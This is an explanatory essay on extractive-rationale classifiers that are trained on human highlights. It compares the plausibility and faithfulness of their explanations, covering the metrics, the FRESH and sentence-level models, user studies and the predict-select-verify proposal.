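# Plausibility and faithfulness in rationale selectors trained on human highlights

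## How selectors are trained on human highlights, and the two properties at issue

A select-then-predict model is a text classifier with two parts. The selector reads the whole text and chooses some of its words, and the predictor receives only those words and outputs a label. The user sees the chosen words as the explanation for the label. These words are called the selection, or often an "extractive rationale". Researchers have built such models for tasks like judging whether a review is favourable or whether a passage supports an answer. For some of these tasks, people have marked the words that serve as evidence, and a developer can train the selector to reproduce these human highlights. The selections then tend to look more sensible. Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether the selections show what the decision was based on.

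A one-line film review, invented by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, is enough to show the mechanics: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." It has thirteen words. Suppose the selector picks the first three. Its output is a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per word:

1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0

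Multiplying the text by the mask, position by position, keeps "Interesting movie about" and blanks out the rest. The predictor reads those three words and outputs "positive". In symbols,

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

where x is the text as a list of word vectors, m_s is the selector, m_p is the predictor and ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The word "disappointed" never reaches the predictor. It does reach the selector, which has the full review as its input.

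### Where the design and the highlights came from

Human highlights predate the two-part model. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to mark phrases in film reviews that recommended seeing or avoiding the film. They asked for enough phrases to make a convincing case but did not require annotators to mark everything. One annotator marked 1,800 reviews whose labels were already known, averaging between eight and nine phrases per review.

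The team aimed to improve accuracy, not to explain a model's output. For each review, they made copies, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and trained a linear classifier to be less confident in the label on each copy than on the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

The same experiments show that highlights hold much of the useful evidence but by no means all of it, and that they record one reader's case for a given label. Four annotators who marked smaller samples ranged from about 5 to about 11 phrases per review. In four cases, one annotator marked a phrase as support for a positive verdict and another marked part of the same phrase as support for an incorrect negative one. A classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse on whole reviews than one trained on the text left after deleting them.

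Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the two-part model in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They trained it on beer reviews using only the reviewers' star ratings, and kept 994 reviews with sentence-level annotations for testing. On the aspect "appearance", 96% of the words their best selector chose were in sentences about appearance. They called the selector the "generator" and the predictor the "encoder", while some later authors use "encoder" for the selector. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) and *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still start from the same two components, trained on labels with an added penalty that controls the length of the selection.

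### Two ways to train on highlights

Training on highlights starts by turning them into targets. Let h_t be 1 if the annotator marked word t and 0 otherwise. Where several people marked the same text, someone has to merge their marks, and *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a common rule: keep a word if at least half of the annotators who supplied highlights chose it. The selector gives each word a probability p_t of selection, and the highlight loss is the binary cross-entropy between the two:

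L_highlight = −Σ_t [ h_t log p_t + (1 − h_t) log(1 − p_t) ]

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 on a word the annotator marked and 2.30 on an unmarked word. The formula needs both halves, because a selector could bring the first half alone to zero by choosing every word in the text. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022), a framework for training extractors alongside a classifier, prints only the first half.

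Under separate training, the developer fits the selector to this loss first, and then fits the predictor on its own:

L_label = −log m_p(y | h ⊙ x)

Here y is the correct label, and the predictor's input is the human highlight, h ⊙ x. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, uses this scheme in its baselines. In the simpler baseline, a small recurrent network classifies each sentence as evidence or not, and a second network of the same design predicts the label from the evidence sentences. In the stronger baseline, each stage is a copy of BERT, a pretrained language model. The BERT selector selects whole sentences for most datasets and single tokens (words or pieces of words) for the two with the shortest texts. The stages share no parameters, and no gradient from the label loss reaches the selector.

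In this arrangement, the predictor trains on the words people marked, but in use it receives the words the selector picked, mistakes included. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) avoids this mismatch by training the predictor on the selector's output. The paper's system, FRESH, also trains its parts one after the other, but in its basic form it needs no human highlights. A third model, trained on the full text, supplies importance scores for the words, and the highest-scoring words become either the selection itself or the selector's training targets. A developer can mix human highlights into those targets.

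Joint training updates both parts together. With a highlight term added, the loss is

L_joint = E_z [ −log m_p(y | z ⊙ x) + λ₁ Σ_t z_t + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_(t−1)| ] + λ₃ L_highlight

where z is a mask drawn at random according to the selector's probabilities and E_z is the average over such draws. The λ₁ term charges for every selected word. The λ₂ term charges for every switch between selected and unselected, and so favours phrases over scattered words. Setting λ₃ to zero gives, in essence, the original objective of Lei and colleagues, who used squared error in place of the log term because star ratings lie on a scale. DeYoung and colleagues trained a version with the highlight term and a version without it, which makes their benchmark a useful place to look for the effect of highlights.

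The selector's choice is all or nothing, so ordinary gradients cannot pass through it. The solution in the 2016 model was to sample a few masks, compute the full cost of each, and average the quantity

cost(z) · ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ_s

over the samples, with θ_s standing for the selector's parameters. A training step against this gradient makes expensive masks less likely relative to cheap ones. The estimate is noisy, and Jain and colleagues give its high variance and its sensitivity to settings as their reason for separating the two stages.

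The difference between the schemes that matters for trust is which signals train the selector. A selector trained separately on human highlights learns only from agreement with the annotator. Joint training adds the label loss, which rewards any mask that helps this particular predictor get the label right, for whatever reason. The weight λ₃ sets the balance between the two signals, and a selector can largely satisfy both if the masks that match the highlights also let the predictor recover the label.

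Some models trained with highlight supervision let the classifier see the unmarked words. *Less Is Moral* (2026), on detecting moral language, pretrains its selector with the same token-level cross-entropy plus a penalty on jumps in probability between neighbouring tokens. These probabilities then shift the attention weights that the classifier uses to average over the text. Unmarked words count for less, but the classifier can still use them.

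### Plausibility and faithfulness

The usual definitions come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either one without the other. Their example is a component trained on human-written justifications to write a prose justification for another model's decision. Its output may read very well, but nothing ties it to the decision. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where the stakes are legal, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasons. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) still assess methods on both properties in *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey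 of explanation methods for language models, and call the tension between the two well known.

Researchers measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations or, far more cheaply, by computing how much the explanations overlap with human highlights. Three overlap measures are common, all part of the ERASER benchmark. Suppose the annotator highlighted "Interesting movie" in the review above, and the selector picked "Interesting movie about".

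*Token F1* combines two fractions. Precision P is the share of selected words that the annotator also marked, here 2/3. Recall R is the share of marked words that the selector found, here 2/2. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.8

*Intersection-over-union F1* works on spans. For a selected span S and a highlighted span H, the overlap is

IOU = |S ∩ H| / |S ∪ H|

which is 2/3 in the example. A span counts as a match if its IOU with some human highlight exceeds 0.5, and the F1 score then uses matched spans in place of matched words. The threshold makes this measure abrupt. Had the selector picked "Interesting movie about the history", the IOU would be 2/5 and the span would count as a miss, though token F1 would still be 0.57.

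*Area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) suits selectors that score each word but don't fix a cut-off. Each possible cut-off gives a precision and a recall, and AUPRC is the area under the curve through these pairs. It equals 1 when every marked word scores higher than every unmarked one. In the ERASER results, the AUPRC of random scores ranges from 0.01 on a set of long articles about medical trials to 0.59 on a set of short questions, so the same AUPRC can be far better than random on one dataset and no better than random on another.

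Scores also need an upper reference point, because people do not fully agree on what to mark. DeYoung and colleagues compared annotators with the majority vote or with the existing highlights, and found an average F1 of about 0.80 on film reviews and 0.65 on the short questions. A selector that reaches 0.65 on the short questions therefore matches the reference about as closely as a person does.

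All three measures compare the selection only with the human highlight, so attaching a different predictor to the same selector would leave every overlap score unchanged. The highlights also justify the correct label. Chan and colleagues point out that this makes the highlights a noisy target whenever the model predicts another label, since nobody has marked the evidence for that label.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

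Faithfulness is harder to put a number on. The common approach is to erase part of the text and see how the model's probability moves. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores. Write m(x)_j for the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted label j on the full text x, r for the selection, and x∖r for the text with the selection removed:

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j

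Sufficiency measures how much the probability falls when the selected text is all the classifier receives, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when the selected text is removed from the full text, so higher is better. Comprehensiveness applies the idea behind the film-review copies of 2007, that deleting the evidence should make the classifier less sure.

Take an ordinary classifier that reads the full text, with invented probabilities. On the whole review it gives "positive" 0.90. On "Interesting movie about" alone it gives 0.84. On the remainder, "the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", it gives 0.35. Then

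sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06

comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

Both scores support the explanation. The three words alone give nearly the same probability as the full text, and without them the classifier would change its answer. Either score can be negative. If the selection alone had produced 0.96, sufficiency would be −0.06, meaning that the other ten words had been lowering the probability. A negative comprehensiveness score is odder, because it means that the classifier became more confident when the words that supposedly explain its prediction were removed.

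A selection can also score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. Suppose a long review praises a film in five sentences and the selection contains only one of them. That sentence may be enough to predict the label, but removing it may not change the prediction, because the other four remain.

For methods that rank words without fixing a cut-off, the benchmark repeats the calculation at several lengths: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The aggregate for comprehensiveness is

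1/(|B| + 1) · Σ_k [ m(x)_j − m(x∖r_k)_j ], for k = 0 to |B|

where |B| is the number of lengths, here five, and r_k is the set of words up to the k-th length. The k = 0 term removes nothing and adds zero, so five drops that average 0.30 give a score of 0.25. Sufficiency has the same form with m(r_k)_j in the second place. Chan and colleagues use the same five lengths.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. In the ERASER results on film reviews, ranking words at random gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. On the same classifier, LIME, which estimates each word's influence by perturbing the text many times, gave 0.187 and 0.093. These scores are for a classifier that reads the full text, and m(x) has no obvious meaning for a predictor that has only ever received selections.

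### The datasets

Most of the evidence on highlight supervision comes from five English datasets. ERASER includes all of them except SST.

- **Movies** has 1,600 training reviews, about 774 tokens long on average, with a positive or negative label and highlighted phrases from the 2007 project and its sequel. The original highlights cover about 9% of the training text. On 50 validation reviews where annotators tried to mark all the evidence, the share was 19%.
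- **SST**, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has 6,920 training sentences of about 17 words, also labelled positive or negative. Chan and colleagues took the highlights from a 2020 release by Carton and colleagues.
- **MultiRC** is a reading-comprehension set with 24,029 training examples. Each pairs a passage of roughly 300 tokens with a question and a candidate answer, and the label is true or false. The questions require information from more than one sentence.
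- **CoS-E** has 8,733 training questions that call for common sense, each with five possible answers. The texts average 28 tokens, and annotators highlighted about a quarter of them.
- **e-SNLI** has some 549,000 training pairs of short sentences. The label says whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The rules for highlighting depended on the label: at least one word in the first sentence for entailment, at least one in each sentence for contradiction, and words in the second sentence only for the neutral pairs.

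On any of these datasets, a developer can add the highlight loss and check whether token F1 rises. But that loss compares the selector's probabilities with the annotator's marks and doesn't measure how the predictor uses the selected words. A user who sees "Interesting movie" beside a positive label wants to know whether the predictor based the label on those words. Does highlight supervision change what users can trust the explanation to show?

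## The view that the architecture guarantees faithfulness

On one view, highlight supervision can change which words are selected but cannot make the selection less faithful. The predictor receives only the selected words, so its label must rest on them. DeYoung and colleagues call such models "inherently faithful" because their construction shows which snippets the predictor used. They computed sufficiency and comprehensiveness only for classifiers that read the full text. For select-then-predict models, they reported accuracy and overlap with human highlights. On e-SNLI, adding the highlight loss to joint training raised token F1 from 0.38 to 0.69, but they did not separately test whether faithfulness had changed.

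Other papers share this view. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, used erasure scores to test explanations of full-text classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of text, but judged select-then-predict models by accuracy alone because they considered those models already faithful. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the design as ensuring that the selected words "were responsible for the classification".

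In the notation used earlier, the argument is that for any two texts x and x′,

if m_s(x) ⊙ x = m_s(x′) ⊙ x′, then m(x) = m(x′)

Two texts that yield the same selection get the same label. Suppose someone changes "disappointed" to "delighted" in the review of the film about Iran, and the selector still picks "Interesting movie about". The predictor then receives the same input and gives the same output. The highlight loss changes the selector's parameters, and therefore which words it picks, but identical selections get the same label whatever the parameters are, and would even if the selector picked words at random.

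### FRESH step by step

Jain and colleagues designed FRESH to exploit this freedom in how the selector works. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Importance scores.** A BERT classifier trains on the full texts and their labels, and then supplies a score for each word. One version uses attention weights from the next-to-last layer, averaged over BERT's attention heads. Another uses gradients, which measure how far the output would move if a word's vector changed slightly.
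2. **Thresholding.** A simple rule turns the scores into a mask. It keeps either the k highest-scoring words or the unbroken run of k words with the highest total. The team set k to the average length of the human highlights, rounded to the nearest tenth of the text, or to 20% where a dataset had no highlights.
3. **Selector.** The thresholding rule can act as the selector by itself. Alternatively, a second BERT learns to reproduce the masks word by word.
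4. **Predictor.** A third BERT trains on the selections and the correct labels. It never receives a full text.

For the thirteen-word review, 20% is about three words. Suppose the scores are 0.25 for "disappointed", 0.20 for "Interesting", 0.14 for "short", 0.11 for "only" and below 0.10 for every other word. The first rule selects "Interesting", "disappointed" and "short". The second might select "only disappointed that", which reads better but omits the favourable word "Interesting".

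The scores may not accurately reflect how the classifier that produced them works. Attention weights are doubtful evidence of what a model used, because each weight applies to a vector that may already mix information from the whole text. Jain and colleagues accept this but argue that it does no harm here, because the selection explains the third model's label, and that model received only the selected words.

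The loss of accuracy was small on some datasets. The best version reached an F1 of 0.94 with 30% of each film review, against 0.95 for a classifier given the full text. On MultiRC, the F1 was 0.67 with 20% of the passage and 0.68 with all of it. The gap was wider on the short sentences of SST, at 0.81 against 0.90. The jointly trained model of Lei and colleagues averaged at best 0.74 on SST, with scores ranging from 0.47 to 0.84 across five random seeds.

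Jain and colleagues also trained versions with human highlights for 20%, 50% or all of the training examples. Accuracy rose slightly on a set of medical trial abstracts but did not improve on MultiRC. If the architecture guarantees faithfulness, all of these versions are equally faithful, whatever their erasure scores.

### The human study

To see whether faithful selections could also be plausible, the team asked people to label examples from the selections, as the predictor does. They drew 100 test examples each from Movies and MultiRC and showed every selection to three crowd workers, who chose a label, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and rated how easy the text was to read from 1 to 5. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the majority chose the correct label.

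| Source of the selection | Movies: accuracy | Movies: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 0.99 | 3.82 | 0.87 | 4.16 |
| Random, one passage | 0.84 | 3.80 | 0.65 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered words | 0.65 | 2.07 | 0.58 | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues' model, one passage | 0.88 | 4.17 | 0.57 | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues' model, scattered words | 0.84 | 2.90 | 0.66 | 2.19 |
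| FRESH, one passage | 0.92 | 3.88 | 0.69 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered words | 0.87 | 3.63 | 0.65 | 2.50 |

People clearly preferred unbroken passages. On film reviews, they found the right label 92% of the time from FRESH's passages, with an average confidence of 3.31. But they also found it 84% of the time from random passages, probably because 30% of a review of more than 700 words is a lot of text. On MultiRC, FRESH's passages beat random ones by only four percentage points and fell well short of the human highlights.

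Jain and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and plausibility are "not mutually exclusive, but also not necessarily correlative". If the architectural argument holds, the film reviews support the first claim well, because those selections are guaranteed to be faithful and people could use them. The second claim rests more on the argument than on the data. Any selector in the table would have the same guarantee once paired with an independent predictor, yet readability on Movies ranges from 2.07 to 4.17. The study cannot measure a correlation between faithfulness and plausibility, because faithfulness does not vary in it. It also did not compare selectors trained with and without highlights.

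### What the guarantee covers

The architecture prevents unselected words from reaching the predictor directly. They can still affect the label because the selector takes them as input, so changing "disappointed" to "delighted" might lead it to select different words. Some selected words may also have no effect on the label. A predictor that receives "Interesting movie about" may not use "movie about", so it is too strong to call each selected word "responsible for the classification".

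Even this limited guarantee has two conditions. The mask must set unselected words to exactly zero, since a word with a small positive weight is still available to the predictor. The predictor must also have no other source of information about the example. On MultiRC, FRESH selects words only from the passage, but the predictor also reads the full question and candidate answer. The label could therefore depend on the wording of the question while the user is shown a sentence from the passage as the rationale.

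DeYoung and colleagues add in a footnote that they assume the selector and predictor are independent. They also call jointly trained models "inherently faithful", so by "independent" they seem to mean separate modules rather than separate training. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) warns that training the two parts together risks leaking information between them. FRESH avoids joint training, but critics object that even a separately trained selector may first predict a label and then select words that match it.

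A less obvious condition is that the predictor must receive the words themselves and not the selector's internal representations of them. Models like BERT turn each word into a vector, called a contextual hidden state, that can hold information from every other word in the text. It would be cheaper to run such an encoder once and let both parts use its output, but the order of operations matters:

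masking first: m_p(Enc(z ⊙ x))

encoding first: m_p(z ⊙ Enc(x))

Here z is the mask and Enc is the encoder. Masking first removes "disappointed" before the encoder runs. If the encoder runs first, the vector for "movie" may already contain the information that the reviewer was disappointed, so the predictor could output "negative" while the user sees only "Interesting movie about".

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in networks that break a task into small steps, each with its own module. The task was to judge whether a sentence correctly described a pair of images. For the phrase "red car", one module should find all the cars and another should keep the red ones. The first module receives only the vector for "car", but an encoder that has processed the whole phrase can put information about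 "red" into that vector. The first module may then learn to find only red cars, leaving the second module nothing to filter out.

Their remedy was to blank out the other words before encoding. The F1 between the modules' outputs and boxes drawn by annotators rose from 0.28 to 0.33, while task accuracy fell from 69.6% to 67.3%. In models whose modules had also been pretrained on their individual tasks, F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.47 and accuracy fell by about one point. This is indirect evidence for text classifiers, because the F1 measures whether each module does its intended job. But we would expect this improvement if information from the hidden words had been leaking through.

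The architecture does not guarantee faithfulness for the highlight-trained model in *Less Is Moral*, because its classifier can still use unmarked words and because the hidden states it averages are contextual, so each can carry information from other words. The paper therefore tests faithfulness with erasure scores.

### Solving the task from each sentence alone

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, kept the guarantee without using two separate networks. Their model splits a document into sentences and predicts the label from each sentence alone, together with the question or claim where there is one. For sentence i, it produces a score for each possible label, and the highest of these scores, c_i, counts as its confidence. Training minimises

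Σ_i w_i l_i, with w_i = exp(c_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(c_j/τ)

where l_i is the label loss from sentence i, and τ controls how evenly the model spreads its weight. Take two sentences with losses of 0.1 and 2.0. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a total of 0.48, and swapping them gives 1.62, so the model learns to be confident about sentences that lead to the correct label. In use, the most confident sentence becomes the selection, and its label becomes the prediction.

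The model uses the same parameters to select the rationale and to make the prediction. The architecture still guarantees faithfulness because BERT processes each sentence in isolation, so no hidden state can contain information from another sentence. The guarantee therefore depends on keeping the inputs separate, and separate parameters are only one way to do that.

To train on human highlights, the team added a cross-entropy loss that raises the model's confidence in highlighted sentences and lowers it for the others. They tested the model on Movies, MultiRC and FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia articles. The table gives average F1 scores over three runs for the versions that select a single sentence. Selection F1 measures how well the selected sentences match the human highlights, counting whole sentences.

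| Dataset | Label F1, BERT on full text | Label F1, no highlights | Label F1, with highlights | Selection F1, no highlights | Selection F1, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| MultiRC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Movies | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

On FEVER and MultiRC, training on human highlights changed the model's selections far more than it changed the predicted labels. One MultiRC question asks what Mary was doing when Max saw a squirrel, and the candidate answer is "reading". The models trained with and without highlights both correctly labeled this answer "false". The model trained without highlights selected "Max and Mary would go on all sorts of adventures together", while the model trained with them selected "He had seen a squirrel and run to chase it". A human reader would find the second sentence a much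 better explanation, but both selections have the same architectural guarantee of faithfulness.

The model failed on Movies when it was trained without human highlights. A review can both praise and criticise a film, so a sentence of praise taken alone supports the wrong label if the overall verdict is negative. Highlights helped the model find sentences that gave the overall verdict.

FEVER also shows the problem with letting the predictor read more than the selection. The predictor also reads the claim, and some claims contain phrases that give away the label. On a test set built so that such phrases no longer help, label F1 fell to 0.65 without highlights and 0.68 with them. The model rarely used the claim alone, though it had that option, so users would nearly always have seen a sentence of evidence beside the label, even where the claim's wording had strongly influenced the prediction.

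Glockner and colleagues themselves doubt that highlight supervision is harmless. They consider selections learned without it more trustworthy, because the model then selects sentences only for their use in predicting the label. They checked this on MultiRC with versions that could select one or two sentences. The version trained without highlights selected a single sentence 99% of the time, while the version trained with them selected two in 51% of cases. They then looked at examples where both versions gave the same label and the highlight-trained version selected the other's sentence plus one more. When the answer was "true", the shared sentence alone led to the same answer 97% of the time, and the added sentence alone 51%. When the answer was "false", the shared sentence alone did so 79% of the time, and the added sentence alone 99.5%.

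From this they suggest that highlight supervision may add sentences that satisfy the highlight loss but are not needed for the label, so that selections lose "some of their faithfulness". The test is imperfect, since a sentence that is useless alone may still help in combination with others, but it does reveal a gap in the argument. Even though the predictor sees only selected words, highlight supervision can fill the selection with words that the predictor hardly uses.

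### What its defenders concede

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH does not readily show why the selector chose a particular piece of text, and that they do not clearly understand how the predictor uses it. The choice is partly explained in the variant that reads each sentence alone, because that variant picks the sentence that makes the model most confident. A selector that reads the whole text and learns from human highlights lacks this explanation. If it passes on "Interesting movie about" and leaves out "disappointed", the user knows that the predictor never received the unfavourable word, but not why the selector left it out.

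## The view that a convincing selection is no evidence of a faithful one

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a selector's choice of sensible words does not show that it chose them for sensible reasons. They say that people can judge only whether an explanation convinces them, not whether it is faithful, because anyone who already understood how the model reached its label would not need the explanation. Researchers should therefore keep human ratings and human highlights out of any test of faithfulness. They should also run the same tests on models that are supposedly faithful by design, because "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone checks it.

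### Four combinations

*Learn from A Rationalist* gives an example of an explanation that is faithful but not plausible. A model reads radiology reports and predicts cancer. Because of a bias in its training data, the prediction depends on the name of the hospital, and the model selects that name as its explanation. A doctor would care about the symptoms and find this explanation absurd. But it is accurate, and it warns the doctor not to rely on the prediction. The other three combinations follow from changing what the label depends on and what the doctor sees:

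| The label depends on | The doctor sees | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Symptoms | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital's name | Hospital's name | Yes | No |
| Hospital's name | Symptoms | No | Yes |
| Symptoms | Hospital's name | No | No |

A doctor who sees the highlighted symptoms cannot tell whether the model's label depends on them or on the hospital. Measuring their overlap with human highlights does not settle this either, because the overlap score ignores the predictor. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the score can even be unfair, because it penalises an explanation for accurately reporting that the model relies on something people would not expect.

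The select-then-predict architecture makes it harder for a model to show symptoms while basing its label on the hospital. If highlight supervision makes the selector pass on only symptoms, the predictor never reads the hospital's name, and defenders of the architecture can fairly say that supervision has reduced the bias instead of concealing it. But the selector still reads the name, and it might pass on alarming symptoms when the report comes from one hospital and mild ones when it comes from another. The doctor would see real symptoms in both cases, but the label would still depend on the hospital.

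### When resemblance counts as evidence

The four combinations show that neither property implies the other. They do not show that plausibility is useless as evidence. Tall people can be light, but height is still some evidence of weight. What matters is how much more often faithful selections resemble human highlights than unfaithful ones do. By Bayes' rule,

odds(faithful | human-like) = odds(faithful) × P(human-like | faithful) / P(human-like | unfaithful)

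Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of faithful selections and 30% of unfaithful ones look human-like without highlight supervision. Seeing a human-like selection then doubles the odds that it is faithful. If highlight supervision raises both figures to 90%, seeing a human-like selection no longer changes those odds. The objection is strongest for highlight-trained selectors because the highlight loss rewards resemblance to human highlights regardless of what the predictor does with the words.

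*Learn from A Rationalist* takes a similarly moderate position. It says overlap can be somewhat useful, since human knowledge may match the patterns in the training data, but is not an objective measure. Its experiments judge models by their accuracy at a fixed selection length, which shows whether the selected words help the predictor but not why the selector chose them. The paper acknowledges that a jointly trained selector and predictor can still develop a covert way of communicating.

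### Persuading and understanding

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility is something an explainer may aim for but should not count as a mark of a good explanation. People give explanations for many purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame or persuading someone that a decision was right. Persuasion is the explainer's aim, while the person receiving the explanation wants to understand how the decision was made, and may then conclude that it was a bad one. They call the pursuit of plausibility in AI an ethical issue because, when the model is wrong, a persuasive explanation turns an innocent mistake into a lie.

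The argument does not depend on the word "lie", which is a strong word for the output of a network that has no intentions. The highlight loss rewards a selector for choosing the words that an annotator would use to argue for a label, so the selector learns how people justify labels.

People's justifications are not always reliable accounts of their decisions. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites evidence that people can give convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes experimenters had secretly manipulated. Wang argues that a plausible explanation of a choice does not show that the explanation identifies the cause. The paper is about language models that explain human decisions, but the same reasoning applies to explanations of a classifier's decisions.

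User studies give some support to the worry about persuasion. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), 136 participants who were given explanations of a language model's answers found human-made saliency maps, which mark the important words, significantly more helpful than machine-made ones. But participants' satisfaction with the explanations, ratings of their helpfulness and trust in the AI all correlated negatively with task performance. According to the study, good explanations of wrong answers can make people rely on the AI too much. The correlations do not show that the explanations caused the worse performance, but they suggest that ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation helped.

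*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed participants step-by-step written reasoning, some of it flawed. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning contained errors. Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. This may matter for selections because they leave words out, although reading an argument is a different task from reading highlighted words. Neither study compared selectors trained with and without human highlights.

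### Highlights that support a different label

Chan and colleagues observed the mismatch between highlights made for the correct label and a model's wrong predictions in a user study with 50 sentences from SST and five annotators. In one task, the annotators saw a sentence with some words highlighted, guessed which label the model had predicted, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In another, they saw the predicted label and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlighted words fitted it.

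A2R+P was a select-then-predict model with highlight supervision. Its selections matched human highlights well, with a token F1 of 0.71 on the full test set. The best model in the comparison, a version of UNIREX whose classifier reads the full text, reached 0.73.

| Source of the highlighted words | Label guessed correctly | Confidence | Fit with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human highlights | 81.2% | 2.88 | 4.00 |
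| UNIREX | 83.6% | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| A2R+P | 41.2% | 2.83 | 2.97 |

No model had made a prediction for the human highlights, so guesses were scored against the correct label. When shown A2R+P's selections, people guessed the model's label incorrectly more often than correctly, yet they were more confident than with any other model's selections.

One of the sentences was "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description". The human highlight contained "bad" and "ridiculous", and A2R+P selected similar words but predicted "positive". All five annotators gave the selection the lowest rating for fit, although it would have scored highly on overlap with the human highlight. The model made the same mistake on a sentence saying that the "lameness" of a film's title should warn people how bad the film is.

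The architectural guarantee still holds in these cases because A2R+P's predictor received only the selected words. The predictor either treated words like "bad" and "ridiculous" as signs of a positive review or responded to something else about the selection, such as which positions the selector had chosen, and the user cannot tell which. Here the user can at least see that the words conflict with the label, but there would be no such warning if the model reached the correct label for a bad reason.

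The study is small, and the annotators often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa was between 0.13 and 0.25, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chan and colleagues attribute the 41.2% to A2R+P's frequent wrong predictions. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the model's 81% accuracy on the full test set, so the 41.2% may partly reflect the particular sentences or training run. But even at 81% accuracy, for almost one sentence in five the human highlight supports a label the model did not predict.

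They argue that this mismatch is not a serious problem when the classifier and the selector train together, because the classifier is learning to predict the correct label and so the predicted and correct labels will usually match. This is a reasonable defence of highlights as training data, but it does not help with wrong predictions, where a user may most need to know what happened. With only two possible labels, the human highlight then supports the label the model did not predict. Jacovi and Goldberg object to human labels in faithfulness tests because an explanation method should work equally well for correct and incorrect predictions.

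### A summary or supporting evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg describe two natural ways to read the same selection. A user may take it as a summary, made before the decision and containing everything the decision needed, or as evidence, gathered after the decision to support it. Evidence can be incomplete without misleading users who know it is evidence.

They illustrate the difference with an Amazon review of a plastic book holder. The reviewer calls it nice, strong and sturdy, but a little too expensive, and says its clamps tend to fall off. Two fictional models label the review positive, one selecting only the word "nice" and the other selecting enough of the review to serve as a summary.

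If the predictor receives only the word "nice", almost nothing remains for it to compute. If the model weighed the sturdiness against the price, it must have done so in the selector, where the user cannot see it. The single word therefore gives no way to check a claim that sturdiness played no part in the label. The longer selection seems to make the claim easier to check, but both models have the same architecture, and nothing in it forces a selector to behave like a summariser.

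Select-then-predict cannot guarantee the evidence reading, because the selector chooses the words before the predictor produces a label. It cannot guarantee the summary reading either, because that would require a selector that chooses words without predicting the label, and the selector receives the whole text and usually trains on the task. The selector may in effect predict a label and then pick words that lead the predictor to the same one, as in the paper's example of a selector that responds to "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The process would then be "predict-select-predict", with the first prediction hidden from the user. To guarantee a summary, a developer would have to keep the selector from learning anything about the task, and Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no model that met this condition.

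Training the selector separately on human highlights does not answer this objection either. The film-review annotator knew the correct labels when marking the text, so those highlights are evidence for a decision already made. In the book holder review, someone defending a positive label might mark "strong, sturdy", while someone defending a negative one might mark the complaint about the price. To imitate the annotator, the selector has to estimate which label the annotator was defending. The predictor then receives this imitation of after-the-fact evidence, where a user would expect a summary.

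### Predicting before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of the steps so that the evidence reading becomes correct. They call the result predict-select-verify:

1. **Predict.** The predictor reads the full text and outputs a label, ŷ = m_p(x).
2. **Select.** The selector chooses a mask z, which should keep enough words to support that label.
3. **Verify.** The predictor reads only the selected words, and the selection passes if m_p(z ⊙ x) = ŷ.

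The predictor produces the label before the selector runs, so the selector cannot influence the label. The predictor also has the full text, which avoids the drop in accuracy seen with FRESH on SST.

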